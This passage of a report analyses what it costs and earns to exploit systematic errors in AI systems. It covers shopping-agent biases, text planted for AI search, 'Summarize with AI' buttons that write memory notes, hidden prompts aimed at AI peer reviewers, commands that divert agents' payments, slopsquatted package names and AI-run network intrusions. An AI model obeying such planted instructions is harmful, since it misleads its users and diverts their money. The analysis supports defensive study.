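| Favours the first offer or a certain position | Fast sellers, shops that sell positions | No | Tests only |
| Favours certain wording | Sellers | No | Sellers try it, but only tests show gains |
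| Repeats the only source on a subject | Companies, propagandists | No | Yes |
| Obeys a request to remember a company | Companies | Yes | Attempts, effect on sales unknown |
| Obeys hidden text in a manuscript | Authors | Yes | Attempts, effect on verdicts unknown |
| Accepts a false photo of damage | Customers, fraud rings | No, but false evidence | Yes, with losses |

### Shopping agents

AI tools sent 693 percent more visitors to American retail websites in the 2025 holiday season than a year earlier, though from a low base, according to Adobe figures cited in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026). Some agents can now choose a product and pay for it, but the customer usually still has to approve the purchase and may reject a bad choice.

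*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* measured what such agents prefer. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. The researchers randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels across 500 layouts for each of eight kinds of product. They estimate that if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it offset an increase of only 17 percent. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

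An "Overall Pick" label also raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8 or 9 percent. Shops control both positions and labels, so they may gain more from these biases than sellers do.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied a Microsoft simulation of a market with AI agents on both sides. Customers' agents searched for businesses, wrote to them, received offers from the businesses' agents and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 fictional businesses, which were restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as tacos and outdoor seating, at the lowest price.

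Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that first offers had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones, although the advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (60 percent for the first offer and 13 percent for the third). The order of the search results hardly affected the leading models.

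A business can exploit this bias legally by answering faster. The customer loses if the first offer is worse than the others, which may often be the case. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that more results led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers.

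A seller also wants to know what a bias is worth in money. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two equivalent products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point is what the sentence is worth. For headphones, as a percentage of the price, they found:

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
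|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| Best-seller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the rival's text: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

With GPT-4o, the best-seller sentence was worth about $17 on a $130 pair. A sensible customer might also pay more for a popular product, so this isn't necessarily an error. The last row shows a clearer bias, because both sentences state the same fact. The exact percentages are uncertain, as they come from only six pairs of headphones and shifted by up to eight percentage points when the researchers reworded the task.

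The value of a product's position in the list also depends on the test. When two products were identical except for price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2 percent of the price for models whose choices depended on price. That is a much smaller effect than the doubling in the mock shop, probably because the cheaper product was easy to identify, whereas the mock shop's eight products differed in many ways.

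Wording still affects how newer models rank products. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six versions of one product, with the same specifications and nearly the same price. One version used an original text, and the other five used rewrites of it, each by a different method. The researchers gave the links to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok and asked for a ranking. One method's text came first for 66 to 76 percent of the brands, compared with the 17 percent expected by chance. Invented figures do not explain this method's success, because an automatic check flagged only six of the 320 rewrites by this and three other methods for numbers that the specifications did not support. The check flagged all 80 rewrites by the fifth method.

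Kong and colleagues had tuned the winning texts partly on ChatGPT's rankings, but the texts did almost as well with Gemini and Grok. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same texts without web access, ranked them last on average and most often chose the original. A seller whose customers use different assistants can therefore gain with one and lose with another. The test also supplied the links, whereas in practice an assistant must first find the page.

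Even a small uplift can repay a cheap rewrite. The AI rewrites in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* raised a product's share of sales by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Suppose that agents make 100 purchases a day in the seller's category, that each sale earns $5, and that the new text keeps working for 90 days. At the lowest of the three averages, the seller gains:

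100 × 90 × 0.027 × $5 = $1,215

If the text costs $20 to write and test, the seller makes almost $1,200. With only one such purchase a day, the text would bring in $12 and the seller would lose $8.

These gains also depend on what competitors do. Guo and colleagues report that retailers already change their websites to appear in AI recommendations. Market shares add up to 100 percent, so if every seller's rewrite worked equally well, they would all have paid for rewriting without gaining any share.

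### Text planted for assistants

A company can also publish material elsewhere on the web for assistants to find. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post about winning a fictional hot-dog-eating competition. The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the post led ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews to name Germain as the world's best hot-dog-eating technology journalist. The trick apparently required only a claim that no other source contradicted, without any instructions to the AI.

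*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a larger test. The researchers invented ten subjects, including products, places and foods, and published one post about each on three websites that had worked well in an earlier experiment. Every day for a week, they asked ten AI search services three questions about each subject. Of the 2,100 answers, 32 percent cited one of the posts. Nine of the ten subjects appeared in answers within two days. One service, DeepSeek, never cited any of the posts.

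These rates would probably be much lower for a question such as which running shoes to buy, because thousands of other pages also answer it. A company has a better chance with a narrow question that few people have written about, but few people ask such questions.

The main risk is commercial. Google clarified on May 15, 2026 that its spam rules also cover AI answers in its search engine (PPC Land, 2026), and it may act against sites that break them (Search Engine Land, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). Suppose a company earns $10,000 a month from ordinary Google visitors and $200 a month from AI recommendations it gets through spam. The spam is profitable only if the monthly chance of losing a month's worth of those visitors is below 2 percent. A new company with no Google visitors to lose has much less reason to stop.

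Other companies do plant instructions, and Microsoft (2026) found them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep such notes between conversations, so one click may still influence recommendations weeks later unless the user finds and deletes the note.

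Microsoft checked links in emails for 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 legitimate businesses, in fields including finance, health and law. Free tools generate the buttons, so the fixed cost is close to zero. CSO Online's *Companies are using 'Summarize with AI' to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) describes the technique as currently legal, and Google's clarification does not cover what ChatGPT or Copilot stores in memory.

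Nobody has shown what these companies earned from their attempts. Microsoft counted the attempts but not any extra sales, and it reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its Copilot assistant no longer behaved as earlier reports had described.

Planted instructions also tend to be hard for customers to notice. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of the instructions it found on web pages were in places that a browser does not display, such as comments in the page's code. Customers are therefore less likely to see one and think worse of the company.

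Stronger models resist some planted text. In a separate test by Bansal and colleagues, businesses added fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors or direct commands to their descriptions. Customer agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost unaffected, but the commands often diverted all payments to the dishonest business when the agent ran on GPT-4o or a small open model.

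### Hidden instructions to reviewers

Researchers who review papers for journals and conferences sometimes use AI to help. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The instructions ranged from a simple request for a positive review to a detailed scheme for evaluating the paper.

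The paper rejects one defence of the practice, which is that the hidden text is a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Its reason is that the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap would work just as well with a harmless instruction, such as a request to include an unusual word.

The calculation differs greatly from that for a package name. Only a few people review a paper, so n is tiny, but adding a line of hidden text is free and an acceptance can help a career. The potential loss matters most. Suppose an acceptance is worth $10,000 to an author and the hidden text raises the chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points. The text is then worth $500. If exposure would do $50,000 of damage to the author's reputation, adding the text is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 1 percent.

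An author can reduce that risk by removing the text before publication. The 18 manuscripts were easy to catch because their authors had posted them publicly with the text still in place, and some may have copied the idea without much thought. The count does not show whether any reviewer's AI followed the text. Whether there is an AI to influence also depends on the publisher. Elsevier prohibits reviewers from using one, while Springer Nature allows limited use if they disclose it.

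A job applicant could hide similar text in a CV and send it to a hundred employers. If one notices, the applicant loses little, because the others are unlikely to hear about it. Applicants should therefore be more tempted than authors to hide text, provided that employers' systems follow it.

### Refund claims with false evidence

Online shops often refund a damaged item after seeing only a photo. According to the trade publication Practical Ecommerce, they may not ask for cheap or perishable goods back, because shipping and inspecting them would cost more than they are worth. Image generators can now produce convincing photos of fake damage. If an automated refund system accepts such photos from anyone, attackers can exploit this systematic error without planting instructions, and the payment follows automatically, as in click fraud.

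One fraud ring bought cheap items from home and fashion retailers, used AI to alter photos so the items looked broken, and received instant refunds while keeping the goods. Forter, the company that stopped the ring, put its size at $800,000, according to Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising*.

Whether a false claim pays depends on what the item is worth to the person making it. If p is the price, v the item's value to the claimant, c the cost of making the claim and a the success rate, the claimant profits on average if:

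a > (p − v + c) / p

Suppose an item costs $30 and a false claim costs $1 to prepare. A fraud ring that can resell the item for only $15 needs more than 53 percent of its claims to succeed to make a profit. A customer who wanted the item anyway values it at the full $30 and needs a success rate of only about 3 percent. A system that catches most false claims can therefore be unprofitable for a ring but still profitable for ordinary customers. The formula leaves out the customer's risk of losing the account.

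It is unclear how common AI-generated fake damage claims are. According to Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026), Forter found in its data that they are the fastest-growing form of return abuse. But Forter sells fraud prevention, and fast growth can start from a low level. The retailer Bogg told Digiday that it sees such cases only a couple of times a month. Employees approve many refunds, so not every successful claim exploits an AI.

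Fraudsters have made similar claims on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026). Mondaq points out that second-hand marketplaces such as Vinted are especially exposed because their goods are already worn. The potential gain is larger outside retail. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) notes that insurers, banks and employers also pay out based on photos of damaged cars, cheques or receipts.

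### Influence instead of money

Some exploiters want to spread propaganda rather than make money. Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It copies most of its material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, which keeps the cost per article low. Few people read it directly, and The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, therefore warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people (Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025)). The group calls this "LLM grooming".

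In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports much less disinformation in answers to 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked stories, put to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to figures quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The paper attributes such references to "data voids", subjects on which credible sources have published little, and finds little evidence of deliberate grooming.

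Both studies are small, and their results are compatible. NewsGuard asked only about stories that the network had promoted, and credible sources may have said little about some of them. The voids may also fill over time. In a later test described in the UTS article, ChatGPT and Copilot both called two of NewsGuard's stories false and linked to fact-checks.

The dispute is mainly about whether the network causes the errors on purpose. But a propagandist can deliberately use a data void by inventing a story that nobody has yet had reason to deny. The experiment with ten invented subjects suggests that a few posts may be enough to do this, though few people ask about a story they have never heard of.

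Such a campaign does not have to make a profit. Suppose it costs $100,000, people ask chatbots 1,000 relevant questions a day, and 5 percent of the answers repeat the false story for a year. That is 18,250 answers at about $5.50 each. A thief would have to earn more than that from each answer. A government that wants people to believe the story only has to prefer those answers to whatever else $100,000 would buy, such as advertising or broadcasts, and it may keep spending without knowing whether anyone was persuaded. If defenders double the cost per answer, the same budget buys half as many answers, but the campaign has no break-even point to fall below.

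## What does it cost to find and use an error, and how long does it last?

A propagandist can keep paying for answers that earn nothing, but an attacker who wants a profit has to recover the fixed cost before the attack stops working. For an invented package name or a phantom domain, the costs arise in this order:

| Step | Typical cost | When the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Querying models | About $1,160 for a large search | Once per search |
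| Choosing targets | Mostly labour | Once per search |
| Registering the name | Nothing for a package, roughly $10 to $15 a year for a .com domain | Once per name |
| Building the package or website | Mostly labour | Once, with small changes for each name |
| Avoiding detection | New accounts, convincing documentation | More with every name |
| Collecting money | Money mules, or hours of negotiation | Once per victim |

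The last of these costs reduces the net gain, and the others make up the fixed cost.

The $1,160 is Churilov's estimate of the fees for putting about 40,000 questions to each of five models. DeepSeek V3.2 was the cheapest at $11, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $427. An attacker could save money by starting with DeepSeek, because any name that all five models invent must appear in its answers. DeepSeek invented packages in about 1,060 answers. Putting just those questions to the other four models would cost about $30 more and show which names recur, although it would miss names that the other models invent only in reply to different questions. A search for widely shared names might therefore cost about $41, which would lower the break-even hit rate in the earlier example from 1.9 percent to 0.07 percent.

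However, these figures leave out labour. Somebody has to write software that extracts the names and checks them against the registries, and Churilov's first version wrongly classified many real packages as invented. At $62 an hour, the rate Heiding and colleagues assumed for an engineer, a 40-hour week costs $2,480, more than twice the model fees. Coding agents can now do much of this work, so it may take far less than a week.

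In Churilov's data, 4.8 to 5.4 percent of the packages mentioned in answers to AI-written questions did not exist, compared with 2.3 to 3.1 percent for questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. An attacker who uses AI-written questions therefore finds more invented names for the same money, but real developers may be less likely to encounter those names.

An attacker who has a list of names still doesn't know how many people ask the questions that produce them. With packages, this hardly matters, because the attacker can register every name and see which ones people download. But domains cost $12 each, so 100 of them cost $1,200, about as much as Churilov's whole search. Given the earlier figures for requests, lifetime and income, a domain is worth registering only if its hit rate is above 0.02 percent.

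Registering many packages also makes the attacker easier to catch. Security scanners probably accounted for some of the first-day downloads of the empty package that Eriksen published, so they would likely inspect a harmful one early too. If all the packages come from one account, a single report may expose the rest. Separate accounts reduce that risk but take time to set up.

### Errors that follow a pattern

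Some errors take almost no searching to find because they follow a simple rule. For example, the assistant that Spira and colleagues tested turned a skill's catalogue title into an identifier. Someone who knows such a rule can apply it to a new project on the day the project appears, before any user has asked a model about it.

A rule for predicting which names a model will invent saves money only if it produces few candidates. Many invented names are one character away from a real one, but a ten-character name has more than 700 variants that close, counting letters, digits and hyphens. Registering all of them would be free but conspicuous. Asking a model the relevant question ten times costs about 6 cents and would show which variant, if any, it produces most often.

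### How long an exploit lasts

Takedowns, blocking and model updates all end an exploit. An attacker can also lose the opportunity if another attacker registers the name first, though Churilov found that only about 1 percent of invented names were registered within six months.

Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton measured how long phishing sites stayed online in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007). Ordinary phishing sites lasted about 62 hours on average, but half disappeared within about 20 hours. One gang, which ran around half of all phishing at the time, kept its domains working for about 95 hours on average by organising its sites differently.

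The average lifetime is much longer than the median because a few sites survived for a long time. The average matters to an attacker with many sites, since total income depends on total time online. An attacker with a single site will more often get something close to the median.

The table applies these lifetimes to the earlier example, in which developers ask 2,000 relevant questions a day and each hit earns an average of $1:

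| Exploit lifetime | Relevant requests | Break-even hit rate, $1,160 search | Break-even hit rate, $41 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60,000 | 1.9% | 0.07% |
| 15 days | 30,000 | 3.9% | 0.14% |
| 62 hours | 5,167 | 22% | 0.8% |
| 20 hours | 1,667 | 70% | 2.5% |

Halving the lifetime from 30 days to 15 halves the number of requests and so doubles the break-even hit rate. If registries removed harmful packages as fast as hosting companies removed phishing sites in 2007, an attacker who had spent $1,160 on a single name would need a very common error to break even, but one who had spent $41 would not. A cheaper search can therefore offset much of the effect of faster takedowns.

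Malicious packages may last longer than phishing sites, because a bank looks for copies of its own login page, while an invented package name has no owner to look for misuse. Sometime after Churilov ran his questions in April 2026, someone published malware on npm under one of the invented names, and npm had removed it by early November. From his data, the package could have been online for a few hours or for several months.

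Removing a package does not stop models from recommending it. At least 23 of the names that Churilov's models suggested had previously hosted malware. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with harmless placeholders, which prevent other attackers from taking the names. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages no longer exist. Churilov regards names with such a history as natural targets, but that is true only of names the registry would let someone register again.

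A model update can remove the error an exploit relies on, even if nobody has noticed the attack. For example, a later version of Claude mostly stopped using the name an earlier version often gave to imaginary experts. Updates can also arrive without warning. While Churilov was collecting answers from a service nominally running DeepSeek V3.2, it began identifying itself as a newer model. An attacker may therefore measure a hit rate on one model and then carry out the attack on another.

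### When small groups become worth attacking

Attackers have usually had to choose between attacking many people in the same way and studying a few valuable victims closely. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models let them do both, because a model can examine unfamiliar software or a stranger's files without taking up a person's time. The model doesn't have to be reliable, since an attacker loses only a tenth of the income if a tenth of the attempts fail.

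To test whether models could find flaws in little-used software, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged flaws in 54 cases. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high-severity. The model fees came to $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw.

One extension fetched its settings from a web domain that the developer had let expire. Anyone who registered the domain could have sent harmful settings to all the extension's users. The expired domain resembles a phantom domain, except that the unclaimed address came from a developer instead of a model.

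Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2025 that such attacks were still too expensive, noting that companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for reports of a similar kind of flaw. If checking each of the model's 54 reports took half an hour at $50 an hour, a serious flaw would cost $540 in total. With fewer than 1,000 users per extension, an attacker would have to earn more than 54 cents from each user to break even. A model that could check its own reports would reduce that to about 9 cents. That is less than the price of an infected home computer, though a flaw in one extension gives an attacker less than full control of a machine.

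The same reasoning applies to invented names. With only 20 relevant requests a day, the $1,160 search in the earlier example could never pay for itself, but a $41 search would do so at a hit rate of 6.8 percent. An obscure programming question could then be worth an attacker's attention, as long as the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

### Taking something different from each victim

Ransomware attackers make the same demand of every victim, because until recently no program could work out what a particular victim would pay most to protect. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do this, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

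The first search was for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70 percent of the items it flagged were really passwords. A language model found over 600, with more than 95 percent correct. The conventional scan cost $1.50 and the model cost $60 to $100, so the model was worth the extra money only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. According to Herley, most passwords are worth less.

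The more novel test was to find material for blackmail. Given all of one employee's emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly concluded that he was having an affair with a colleague. It didn't need an explicit admission in any one message because it could compare how he wrote to his wife and to the colleague. Blackmail, like ransomware, also removes much of the need for money mules.

Searching all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars. If the total were $3,000, that would be $20 per employee, about four times what an attacker could afford in the earlier example with one rich victim in 10,000. But prices have been falling quickly. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price. A similar fall would cut the cost of the blackmail search to 20 cents per employee.

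Models can also adapt an attack to different software. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of five web servers, each running a different program, and told it to record the passwords of people who logged in. It changed the code correctly on all five but failed to restart one of the servers. A criminal would previously have needed a separate attack for each program.

### What AI-run attacks cost in 2026

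Carlini and colleagues expected the costs to fall, and tests of whole attacks suggest they have. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a test network built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, to resemble that of a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Bowley estimated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that each success cost roughly $2,900 to $3,500, while a human expert could do the job in 14 hours for $1,750 to $2,625.

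The institute then built Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

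The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. So the result does not show that a criminal could use the public version to do the same to a real company.

Still, $168 is less than the average price of access to a company network, which Darkweb IQ puts at $439. If every attempt costs $168, an attacker who sells the access makes a profit as long as more than 38 percent of attempts succeed. Real defenders would probably stop many attempts, and the attacker also has to find a buyer.

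Breaking into a network is a different task from finding an error that a model repeats, but a harmful package on an employee's computer can give an attacker initial access. A cheap AI agent can then search the rest of the network for something valuable, which raises the net gain and so lowers the break-even hit rate.

A criminal can download an open model and remove its safeguards, which isn't possible with a model that OpenAI runs. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. The AI Security Institute, which made the comparison, cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps as quickly.

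Evidence from real attacks is less clear. In early November 2026, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI since September. It said ready-made hacking tools and cheap open models had reduced attackers' costs, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

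Cryptocurrency thefts are some evidence that smaller targets are becoming worthwhile. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* cites counts of 16 hacks in January 2026 and a record 50 in August, when total losses were about half those of July. zkSecurity, which sells security audits, attributes the change to AI, but the counts do not show how the thieves found the flaws. The average loss in August was still about $2.7 million, so these targets were not small by the standards of a package attack.

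### Defenders can run the same searches

A defender can use the same models to look for the same errors. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several of the latest models to search a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real faults.

Invented names suit this approach particularly well. A registry or a model's developer can ask the model the same questions as an attacker, for the same $1,160 or less, and block the names it finds. The two searches are more likely to find the same names when the model's errors are concentrated on a few. If a defender blocks 90 of the 100 equally common names that an attacker would have found, the attacker has to spread its cost over the remaining ten, which raises the break-even hit rate per name in the earlier example from 0.02 to 0.2 percent.

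Defenders, however, are slower to act on what they find. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if their agent damages a stranger's server, but a company may have to stop work if its agent damages one of its own. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, also expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, but think a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage.

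Small projects may have nobody to fix flaws. Carlini and colleagues reported every confirmed flaw to the developers of the browser extensions. Only one developer replied, and that developer fixed the problem.

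## Have attackers invested in these errors so far?

Some criminals have published malware under package names that models suggest, but no reported case yet shows the whole sequence, from a criminal who searches a model for errors to a victim who loses money. One might expect criminals to have taken the best names already, because a search for invented package names can cost as little as $41 and registering a package is free.

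### An accidental experiment

On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket his list of names that all five models had invented. The next day he mistakenly put the same list in a public code repository, where it stayed until November 7. This gave him a way to test whether attackers look for such lists. If they do, they should have registered the published names more often than the other 2,178 invented names, which he never published.

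Attackers apparently have not invested in these errors so far. By November 7, someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0 percent) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1 percent). Those 24 names were typically available for about three months before someone registered them.

These two groups differ slightly, because names that all five models invent tend to be more common. Before checking any registry, Churilov therefore chose to base his main comparison on unpublished names that exactly four models had invented, and he matched the groups by frequency and length. Nobody had registered any of the 87 published names, while 2 of the 101 unpublished names were taken. The difference is −2.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −6.9 to +2.5, so the data are compatible with no effect and are evidence against a large one.

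A modest effect could easily have escaped notice. Churilov calculates that comparing groups of this size would reliably detect a rise from 1 percent only if the rate reached about 10.5 percent. Even if publication had doubled the rate from 1 to 2 percent, there would have been a 17 percent chance of seeing no registrations among 87 names. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy was downloaded only 20 times. Outsiders could have registered at most 53 of the 104 names, which lowers the rate for the published group regardless of how interested attackers were.

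The experiment also tests only whether a public list attracts attackers. Someone who queries the models directly can find names from either group, so equal registration rates do not mean that attackers ignore AI errors. Testing whether they seek such names would require a third group of equally plausible names that no model invents. Developers would register some of those too, for their own projects.

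### What a registration shows

Of the 25 registered names, one hosted malware, which npm removed. Two belonged to empty packages, one of them openly described as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22. The share of invented names that hosted malware is therefore between 0.04 and 1.0 percent, depending on what those 22 packages contain.

Even when a package with an AI-invented name contains malware, we can't tell from that why its publisher chose the name. Many invented names are one character away from a real one, so an attacker may have been targeting people who mistype. Criminals have done this on npm since at least 2017, according to Durnas in *What is Slopsquatting?* A researcher may also register a name to keep criminals from getting it.

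The same doubt applies to the 23 or more suggested names that had hosted malware before Churilov queried the models. The ten PyPI cases date from before 2026. Attackers clearly found these names attractive, but they may have chosen them to exploit human mistakes. The models may also have learned some of the names from code or reports that mentioned the malware. Churilov found 15 more suggested names that belonged to withdrawn npm packages, and two of those also have malware records.

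### Did phishers follow the models to phantom domains?

Unit 42 made the stronger claim in June 2026 that criminals are already registering the domains that models invent. Its researchers generated 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and ran them on two small models from 2025 at three temperature settings. The prompts exploited known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. A question about a brand's billing portal, for example, implies that the brand has one. Ordinary users would probably see fewer invented addresses than the researchers did.

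The answers contained 2.1 million different web addresses:

| What the team found | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses that security systems flagged as malicious | 13,229 (0.6%) |
| Other high-risk addresses, such as parked domains | 41,313 (1.9%) |
| Addresses that led nowhere | 809,455 (37%) |
| Unregistered domains behind those addresses | about 250,000 |

The figure of 250,000 unregistered domains is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Unit 42 classifies only about 87,630 of the dead addresses as having an unregistered main domain, and describes the others as invented pages or subdomains of domains that exist. An attacker may therefore be able to buy far fewer than 250,000.

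The 13,229 malicious addresses are also weak evidence of attackers' plans, because a model can repeat a harmful address from its training data, and a criminal may have set up the site without AI in mind. About two-thirds of the addresses spread malware and a sixth were phishing pages, so models sometimes send people to dangerous sites.

More direct evidence comes from domains that Unit 42 put on a watch list before anyone owned them. It describes five that were registered 23 to 51 days after the models produced them. On March 8, 2026, both models invented a domain for an online marketplace run by a national postal service, one of them even at the lowest temperature. On March 31 a criminal registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected card details. Another of the five domains hosted a site that imitated a postal service and offered a harmful Android app.

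Unit 42 infers that the criminal got the marketplace domain from a language model's prediction, as Unit 42's own system did. The criminal had certainly used an AI coding assistant, but the logs Unit 42 describes concern copying the real shop and programming the fake one. They do not show anyone asking a model for an address.

Phishers could have thought of these domains without AI. They often add a word such as "login" or "business" to a brand's name, and several of the registered domains follow this pattern. Models learn the same conventions from the web. If the watch list really held 250,000 domains, it had about 270 for each brand, so phishers would probably have chosen at least one of them independently. A fair test would compare the list with an equally long one made by combining brands with common words, and count how many fraudulent registrations each contains. Unit 42 reports no such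 comparison.

A sixth case supports the simpler explanation. On April 1, 2025, a criminal registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates, and the models produced the same domain 11 months later. One of those models was not released until June 2025. Unit 42 rightly treats the match as confirmation that people and models arrive at the same names, but the match also shows that a phisher can register a name before the models produce it.

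It is also unknown how many victims arrived through AI. The study didn't count them, and phishers usually bring in visitors with emails, text messages or advertisements. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* classifies the findings as harm that has already happened, but its text is AI-generated and based on the same study. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such domains, so it gains if the threat looks urgent, but its business also gives it data on new registrations that few others have.

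A phisher who buys a domain for an email campaign pays the same fee whether or not a chatbot also recommends the domain, so any visitors the chatbot sends cost nothing extra. Criminals can therefore profit from a systematic error without investing in it or even knowing about it.

### Three package names

Reports of slopsquatting often cite download counts, but a download means only that the registry sent out a copy. Security scanners download packages too, and one computer may fetch the same package many times. If a person or agent tries to install a package that does not exist, the attempt leaves no download. A download causes harm only if the package's code runs and does something damaging.

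| Package | Who registered it | Downloads | Link to AI | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli | A researcher | Over 30,000 in three months | Models kept suggesting the name | None |
| react-codeshift | A researcher | About 86 in six days, then a couple a day | The name came from AI-written files | None |
| unused-imports | Somebody who later claimed to be a researcher | 233 a week in early February 2026 | The name looks like one a model would invent | Collected data on users' machines |

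In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending huggingface-cli, a Python package that did not exist. The real tool has a different install command. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and Durnas reports more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the instructions for one of its public repositories, so some of those downloads may have come from people following these instructions rather than a model's recommendation.

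Eriksen registered the empty npm package react-codeshift in January 2026. After an initial rush, it had only a few downloads a day. Even if agents made all of those later downloads, an attacker would have gained access to only a handful of machines.

Only unused-imports contained hostile code. Koi Security, which sells software that vets packages, found it in October 2025 among 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total. It named the campaign PhantomRaven and wrote that the publisher had chosen names that AI assistants invent. Its report gives examples of such names but no record of a model suggesting them. The real package is called eslint-plugin-unused-imports, and a person could easily leave out the prefix. Durnas calls the name consistent with slopsquatting but says that nobody can prove what the attacker intended.

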